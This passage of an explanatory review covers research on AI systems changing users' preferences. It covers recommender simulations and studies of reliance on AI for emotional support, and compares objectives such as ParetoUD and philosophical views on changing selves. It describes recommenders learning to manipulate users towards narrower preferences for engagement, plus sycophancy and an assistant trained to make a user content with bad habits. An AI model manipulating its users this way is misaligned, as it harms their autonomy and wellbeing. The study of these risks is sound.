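The researchers also needed to estimate how preferences would change naturally. Ideally, they would observe users who could see and consider all the content, but nobody can do that. They used a recommender that selects items at random instead. They then trained recommenders to maximise

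engagement by current preferences + engagement by initial preferences + engagement by natural preferences

with equal weight on each. The last two terms act as a penalty on changing users. An item that people enjoy only because the recommender has changed them scores well on the first term but poorly on the others.

The table shows the average total scores over 1,000 simulated sequences, using the true rules by which the simulated users changed:

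| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement and drove users into a narrow range of preferences. The items users chose had almost no value when judged by their initial preferences. The one-step recommender shifted users' preferences in the same way, but less.

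Adding the penalty to the long-horizon recommender raised its score by initial preferences from −0.08 to 6.21, which is unsurprising because the recommender was trained on this measure. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it left the recommender with lower engagement than the one-step version without a penalty.

A real developer wouldn't know the true rules. When the researchers trained the penalised long-horizon recommender using the network's forecasts instead, it did nearly as well, scoring 5.61 by initial preferences and 4.43 by natural ones. The network was less reliable at measuring harm. It estimated that the original unpenalised long-horizon recommender would score 2.05 by natural preferences, but the true score was −1.09. The network still ranked that recommender below the penalised one, but a developer who looked only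 at the estimate would have thought the unpenalised recommender served users' natural preferences fairly well.

The researchers acknowledge that they chose the setting so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to change users, and that this may not happen in other settings. Real people's preferences also depend on their wider beliefs and experiences. The penalty can't distinguish harmful changes from good ones, so it would discourage a recommender from helping someone discover a new interest.

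### Changes in whom people turn to for support

Experiments with real people have tested whether using AI changes preferences, but not whether a system learned to change them because that increased its reward. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or another person.

In two of the experiments, participants said whether they would rather talk to an AI or a human stranger, then had a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the AI and the human listeners had the same instructions to be supportive. The main analysis covers 944 people. After the conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time,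 compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The effect was significant both for people who had initially chosen the AI and for those who had chosen a human.

Most of the gap between the groups seems to come from people who warmed to human strangers after talking to one, which is a different emphasis from the paper's. Before the conversation, about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had chosen the AI. Afterward, the AI group's preference for AI had risen by only about 2 percentage points, while the human group's had fallen by about 17. These changes are approximate because the later question was worded slightly differently. A third group that talked to nobody would have helped to separate the effect of talking to an AI from that of talking to a human.

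Some of the change may also reflect learning. After talking to the AI, people rated its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had expected. They may have wanted the same things from a listener as before and discovered that an AI could provide them. This would still be influence in a DR-MDP, which counts new beliefs as a change in cognitive state. But most people would find it less worrying than if a system made them stop wanting human company.

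A month-long experiment with OpenAI gives better evidence of a shift towards AI. It uses data from the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues mentioned earlier, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the trial, participants said whom they would choose for talking about personal issues, and they could pick both a chatbot and a human:

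| Assigned topics | Chose AI, before → after | Chose a human, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

After adjusting for initial preferences, the odds of choosing AI were 3.03 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (95% confidence interval 2.09 to 4.38), and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group (1.55 to 3.25). The odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group (0.38 to 0.83), but the open-ended group did not differ significantly from the non-personal group.

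The comparison with the non-personal group suggests that the content of the conversations mattered, not just the passage of time or familiarity with ChatGPT. But every group used AI, so the trial can't show how preferences would have changed without it. The analysis also leaves out more than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mostly because they missed surveys or daily tasks. And participants reported whom they would choose rather than whom they actually turned to.

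People whose conversations contained more validation of their feelings were more likely to choose AI afterwards. Validation may have changed their preferences, or people already drawn to AI may share more feelings for it to validate. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots avoids this ambiguity because the researchers set the chatbot's behaviour. The relationship-seeking versions raised people's intentions to seek AI companionship by 5.83 percentage points compared with the relationship-avoiding ones (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). The effect peaked at a moderate dose of relationship-seeking, as did the chatbot's appeal.

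Some changes occur whichever version of a system people use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, participants in every experimental group felt closer to the model and disclosed more to it over successive sessions. Personalisation alone therefore can't explain these increases, and the study doesn't establish whether closeness led to disclosure or the reverse.

### Whether reward caused the change

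None of these experiments with people rewarded a system for changing preferences. Shi and colleagues told the AI in the short conversations to be supportive, and Kirk and colleagues adjusted their chatbot by hand. Only the recommender simulation, which used simulated users, connects the reward to the change in preferences.

Carroll and colleagues regard the sycophancy and clickbait of existing systems as consistent with the incentives in their model. But both could also arise because people already like flattery and sensational headlines, without any change in their preferences.

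Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of the same assistant, one on immediate ratings and one on total ratings over a month. They would then randomly assign new users to one of the copies or to no assistant, and later ask everyone to make the same comparisons. If the copy trained on monthly totals changed people's choices more, and in ways that made high ratings easier to get, that would be good evidence that the longer-term reward was responsible. The experiment might produce an assistant that manipulates its users, so the researchers would need to limit its topics, stop early if harm appeared, and tell participants beforehand that the assistant might change what they want.

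## Which preferences should count when they change

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice, a user with health problems, tells her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. Some reversals are only noise, as studies of repeated moral choices show. But if Alice means both requests, the assistant may know exactly what she wanted each time and still not know which request to follow.

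Training can hide this conflict without resolving it. In a second version of the example, the developer trains the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied, but at the start she would have been horrified by this outcome.

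Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every set of preferences the person could come to have. More data can't resolve this ambiguity, so the developer has to choose an objective, which determines which preferences count.

### Eight possible objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives on several examples, including two described earlier. In one, a recommender can turn Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories. In the other, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. In a third example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which would energise her. She doesn't want to be nudged when she's tired, but once energised, she wants the nudges even for times when she is tired.

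The table shows the best policy under each objective, if Bob starts as a non-believer and there are more than two steps:

| Objective | Preferences that score each action | Bob | Would-be poet | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at that moment | Show theories | Do nothing | Nudge |
| Final | Those the person has at the end | Show theories | Push him to write until the last step | Nudge |
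| Initial | Those the person had at the start | Do nothing | Push him to write | Do nothing |
| Natural-shift | Those the person would have had without the system | Do nothing | Push him to write | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Those at that moment, with influence forbidden | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic | Those at that moment, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Push him to write | Do nothing |
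| Privileged | One set that the developer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | All reachable ones, each compared with inaction | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing |

Many people would leave Bob and the poet alone but nudge Diana. None of the objectives produces all three results unless the developer chooses which preferences to privilege separately for each person.

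The case for real-time scoring is that the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. But real-time scoring also rewards a system for making that person easier to please, as Bob's example showed.

Final scoring judges everything by the preferences a person ends with, because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. But it ignores their earlier preferences, so it rewards turning Bob into a believer even over a single step. In the poet's case, the highest-scoring policy pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, so that he ends up ambitious again and approves of the years he hated.

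Initial scoring ignores later changes, so it seems to give the system no reason to cause them. But it can still lock in a bad starting point, or lead the system to push the poet into a life he will dislike. Natural-shift scoring avoids some of the lock-in by letting the target move as it would have without the system. But the poet would have stayed ambitious, so the system still pushes him. It also doesn't reward the system for helping people develop in ways they wouldn't have managed alone.

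Constrained real-time scoring forbids any influence on preferences and then maximises satisfaction at each moment. That protects Bob and the poet, but it also rules out nudging Diana and would rule out most tutors and therapy chatbots.

### Looking only one step ahead

A myopic system leaves the original Bob alone, but as noted earlier, a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Because of the poet's ambition, the first push towards writing scores well at once. A myopic system also keeps serving the preferences a user already has, so if Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, it keeps showing them to him.

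The myopic trainer also can't take actions that help only after a delay. Nudging Diana lowers the reward by 100 at first and raises it only once she is energised, so the trainer leaves her on the couch. A tutor built this way would give up on any pupil who disliked the first lesson.

A myopic assistant would refuse to order Alice fast food only until she changed her mind, so her original instruction would have no effect at the one time she needed it.

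### Trusting one set of preferences

A developer who is confident that one set of preferences is right could use it to score everything. One candidate is what a person would want under better conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition", is based on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. For Alice, this might mean asking what she would choose if she were calm and understood the health risks.

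Nobody can put Alice in that position, though. Carroll and colleagues note that the philosopher Roderick Firth, who proposed a similar standard in 1952, thought the ideal judge would have to be omniscient. The developer must therefore guess what an informed Alice would want, and two developers could reasonably guess differently. One might guess that she would insist on the diet, and the other that she would decide one burger does no harm.

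It might seem that a general rule could pick the right preferences from the scores. The examples of Bob and Diana show why it can't:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob, or tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer, or energised Diana | −100 | 100 |

The two cases are mathematically identical, so any rule that uses only the scores and the way preferences change must treat them alike. Someone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but the recommender should not nudge Bob is relying on something else, perhaps that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy.

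One reply is that the model should include those facts. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that anyone could list every relevant fact for a system that deals with hobbies, travel and politics. The judgement about Diana is also disputable, because she may simply need a rest.

Even the right choice of preferences doesn't guarantee that the person will keep them, as the poet's case shows.

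### Requiring every preference to agree

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between preferences. A preference is reachable if some policy could bring it about. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

expected score of the policy by θ ≥ expected score of inaction by θ, for every reachable θ

where θ is again the person's cognitive state. Among the policies that pass, the developer keeps those that are Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better by one preference and at least as good by all the rest. The name ParetoUD combines the two conditions.

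The rule compares scores only within each preference, so a point needn't mean the same to Bob before and after he becomes a believer. The rule can also permit influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's preferences while undecided, as a cook and as a teacher differ on which career is best, but all of them rank staying undecided as worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career, though the rule doesn't determine which.

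With Bob, only inaction passes. Suppose the recommender shows him conspiracy theories in k of n steps. By his original preferences, the total is

10(n − k) − 100k = 10n − 110k

Doing nothing scores 10n, so a single conspiracy theory fails the test. The believer would gain 200 points from each theory, but a gain to one preference can't make up for a loss to another. Even one nudge for Diana fails for the same reason.

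More generally, if inaction is the single best policy according to even one preference the person could reach, no other policy can pass. Each additional reachable preference adds a condition without removing any. These preferences include ones that only manipulation would produce, so a preference that nobody should ever have can still rule out a useful policy.

Alice's two requests also leave the system few acceptable responses. Early Alice would object if it helped her order fast food, and later Alice would object if it refused. Suggesting a healthier version of the meal might be acceptable if both prefer that to no help at all.

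*Constructive Alignment* objects that the rule would often recommend inaction. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a system that recommends conspiracy theories but less so for a trainer or a tutor, because doing nothing leaves people with their existing problems.

A change can also pass the unanimity test and still make someone feel worse. In another of the paper's examples, a man wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one less than he aims for, so he drinks one and scores his situation at −1. An assistant can make him worry about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This change passes the test, but the man is now anxious and wants three units, and he scores his situation at −5. The test doesn't register this loss because it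 holds each preference fixed while comparing outcomes. Under the anxious preference, he is anxious whether he drinks one unit or two, so the anxiety doesn't affect the comparison.

### Parfit on desires that people no longer have

The poet example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the original, a man's strongest desire when he was young was to be a poet, and this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. Now that he is older, he has lost the desire, although he hasn't decided that poetry is any less worthwhile. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives the man a reason to write poems.

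A man who once wanted to write poems may lose that desire. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, and every part of life counts equally, it seems that his old desire should still count. Few people would tell him to spend his evenings writing poems he doesn't want to write, but anyone who dismisses the old desire merely because it is past is not treating all times equally.

One reply is that the reason for the change matters. An old desire should count for little if the person dropped it after learning that it rested on a mistake. If Alice's doctor has told her that she no longer needs the diet, the assistant should stop following the old instruction. If she is just hungry, the instruction should still carry some weight, because hunger is what she was guarding against. Unlike most requests, hers was also meant to hold even if she changed her mind. An assistant could ask whether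 the user intends this when they give such an instruction.

In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), Parfit says he is inclined to think that "now" is no more objective than "here". He thinks this supports caring equally about past and future experiences, whether good or bad. It doesn't follow that past desires count equally, since desires are different from experiences.

*Prudence and Perdurance* holds that reasons for action belong to short-lived stages of a person rather than to the whole person. Early Alice and later Alice would each have their own reasons, and neither would automatically have authority over the other. A defender of this view has to explain why one stage should put up with swimming lessons so that a later one can swim.

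### Paul on experiences that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences, such as becoming a parent, that people can't properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. Paul argues that someone without children can't reliably decide whether to become a parent by imagining how good life with a child would be, because they don't know what the experience will be like and may have different preferences afterwards. She thinks they can still choose rationally if they choose to discover a new kind of life, whatever it turns out to be like.

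People who have had an experience can say whether they are glad of it, but they judge it with the preferences it gave them. If nine out of ten parents are glad they had children, that seems a good reason for others to expect the same. But Bob the believer is also glad he found conspiracy theories. To trust the parents more than Bob, we need some reason to think that parenthood didn't distort their judgement.

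This problem matters when an assistant advises people on large decisions. The assistant could report what others say after making the same choice, and add that their preferences may have changed along the way. A prediction that the user will be satisfied leaves out this possible change in preferences.

### Pettigrew on weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew treats decisions by people whose values change as a problem of combining the views of several selves. Someone who doesn't know what they will value can assign probabilities to the possibilities. They then judge each possible life by a weighted average of the values that their past, present and future selves in that life would give it.

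Bob's case shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose his present preferences get weight w and his future ones get 1 − w. If the recommender does nothing, he doesn't change, and both give a score of 10 per step. If it shows him conspiracy theories, then once he is a believer the score per step is

−100w + 100(1 − w) = 100 − 200w

Doing nothing scores higher when w is above 0.45. With equal weights, the recommender would leave Bob alone, but the trainer would also not get Diana to exercise, because her scores are the same as his. At w = 0.4, the trainer would get Diana to exercise, but the recommender would turn Bob into a believer.

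The method also requires a common scale for different selves, unlike ParetoUD, and a rule for how much weight to give a self that exists only because somebody manipulated the person. Such a self could get less weight, but that requires a way to tell manipulation from ordinary change. Past selves could get more weight when they made sacrifices for the present one, as Alice's did if she gave up food she enjoyed to protect her future health.

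### Judging how the change came about

Under other proposals, whether a changed preference counts depends on the process that changed it. Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, calls a change of values illegitimate when it harms a person's ability to intervene in that change. A trainer that nudges Diana and stops when she says no would pass this test. A recommender that hides every article critical of conspiracy theories would fail, even if Bob ended up content.

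*Constructive Alignment* turns several such standards into constraints. It aims to improve wellbeing but permits only policies that limit how the system changes people. It assumes preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's craving belongs to the first layer and her diet to the second, so her two requests may reflect a conflict that already existed.

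Inner coherence limits the total conflict between layers over time. A developer could measure this conflict by how much the actions favored by each layer differ. Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, judging by their final preferences, would want to change what happened. On its own, reflective endorsement has the same flaw as final scoring, because Bob the believer satisfies it simply by having no regrets.

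Epistemic integrity requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences don't increase on average. Conspiracy theories like Bob's would usually violate this constraint, but a nudge to exercise like Diana's need not, so it can distinguish the two cases using information their scores leave out. The constraint covers only factual errors, not moral disagreements, and somebody has to decide what the facts are.

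Bounded influence compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. If the distance between them at step t is Δ(t), then

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ and B are limits that the developer sets. The paper presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits only the distance from the baseline. A system could move someone the full distance in one step and still comply. The sum counts a lasting change again at every step, so a steady difference of 0.02 would exceed a budget of 0.3 after 15 steps, even if the change was small and welcome. Averaging can hide influence as well. If a system is equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes, their expected preferences may not move at all.

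The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, requires the system to preserve people's options when it is unsure what they want. An assistant that didn't know which of Alice's preferences to follow might avoid signing her up for a year of either kind of meal delivery.

The paper contains no experiments and leaves the distances, limits and baseline for others to specify. It suggests a human tutor as a possible baseline for an educational system, since comparing the system with no teaching would count every lesson as influence. It also acknowledges that how people would otherwise have developed is a poor baseline when that path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. In such cases, leaving preferences alone may do more harm than changing them.

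### Whether the target should move at all

The main argument for a moving target is that today's preferences may be mistaken. People may come to include more animals in their idea of harm, for example, and a system that kept using the old idea would hinder that change. A long-lived system with fixed goals would also impose one generation's choices on the next.

Following people's preferences as they change also has drawbacks. The system must keep collecting information about those preferences, which threatens people's privacy. Anyone who can manipulate the preferences, including the system itself, can also change the system's goals. Fixed goals are appealing for a system that warns people away from buried nuclear waste, because hardly anyone would have a good reason to make it stop. But even that system should be able to change its wording as languages change.

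The nuclear example suggests fixing some parts of the target and letting others move, with stricter conditions for changing the parts that matter most. Alice could set such conditions herself. When she first asks the assistant to refuse fast food, it could ask how she wants to be able to cancel the instruction. She might choose a one-day delay, which would stop a sudden craving from overriding the diet but still let her cancel it after a lasting change of mind. This works only if early Alice chooses reasonable conditions, since she could also try to bind herself permanently.

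### Whether history can show moral progress

If values tend to improve, a system might do better by learning the direction of change than by copying current preferences. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a set of tests for this idea. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to fine-tune a small and a large version of the language model Llama 3 for each of nine centuries. These 18 models stand in for people of their time. The researchers used a questionnaire on morality and worldviews to represent each model's values as a list of 19 numbers.

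The tests move forward one century at a time. In Follow, an AI model learns from the current century's preferences and scores well if its values match them. In Predict, matching later centuries earns a higher score. In Coevolve, the AI and a human stand-in influence each other. The researchers fine-tune the stand-in on both the next century's answers and the AI's answers, then check how far the stand-in's values have moved towards those of later centuries.

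They compared realigning the AI to each century in turn with extrapolating from past centuries. In straight-line extrapolation, a preference that changed from −1 to +1 becomes +3 in the next century, so the training data include that comparison three times. The other method fits a curve to three centuries and looks two centuries ahead. These are the scores when each round of direct preference optimisation started from the previous century's model:

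| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realign to the current century | 7.03 | 31.7 | 36.7 |
| Extrapolate along a straight line | 6.95 | 31.3 | 36.5 |
| Extrapolate along a curve | 6.68 | 30.1 | 39.0 |

Extrapolation didn't help even in Predict, which was designed to reward it. The curve did best in Coevolve, but simple realignment with RLHF scored 38.6 there, so the ranking may depend on the training method. Qiu and colleagues describe the results as exploratory.

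The models that stand in for people from each century are also weak. When prompted about how God and the king are related, the 13th-century model outputs that "in many monarchies" people consider the king to be appointed by God, which sounds more like a modern textbook than medieval writing. Nearly all the texts are in English. The mix of sources also changes over time, so a difference between two centuries may come from comparing religious books with legal documents. Extrapolation also can't produce a moral concept nobody has yet thought of.

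Even with better data, Qiu and colleagues' scores would treat closeness to later centuries as progress, because the researchers deliberately make no assumption about which direction is progress. A model with better values than ours would lose points for differing from the 21st century. Trends can also reverse. In the texts they studied, the prominence of religion peaks in the 16th century and drops sharply after the 17th, so someone extrapolating from the years before the peak would have predicted that it would keep rising.

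A historical trend shows how values changed but not whether they improved. Judging improvement requires a standard that doesn't depend on which side won. The abolition of slavery meets such a standard, because its supporters could point to the suffering of enslaved people and to the false beliefs used to justify slavery. Those reasons would have been just as good if abolition had failed. Recent trends are harder to interpret, because AI systems may have helped cause them. A system that treated such a trend as progress might be learning from changes it helped cause.
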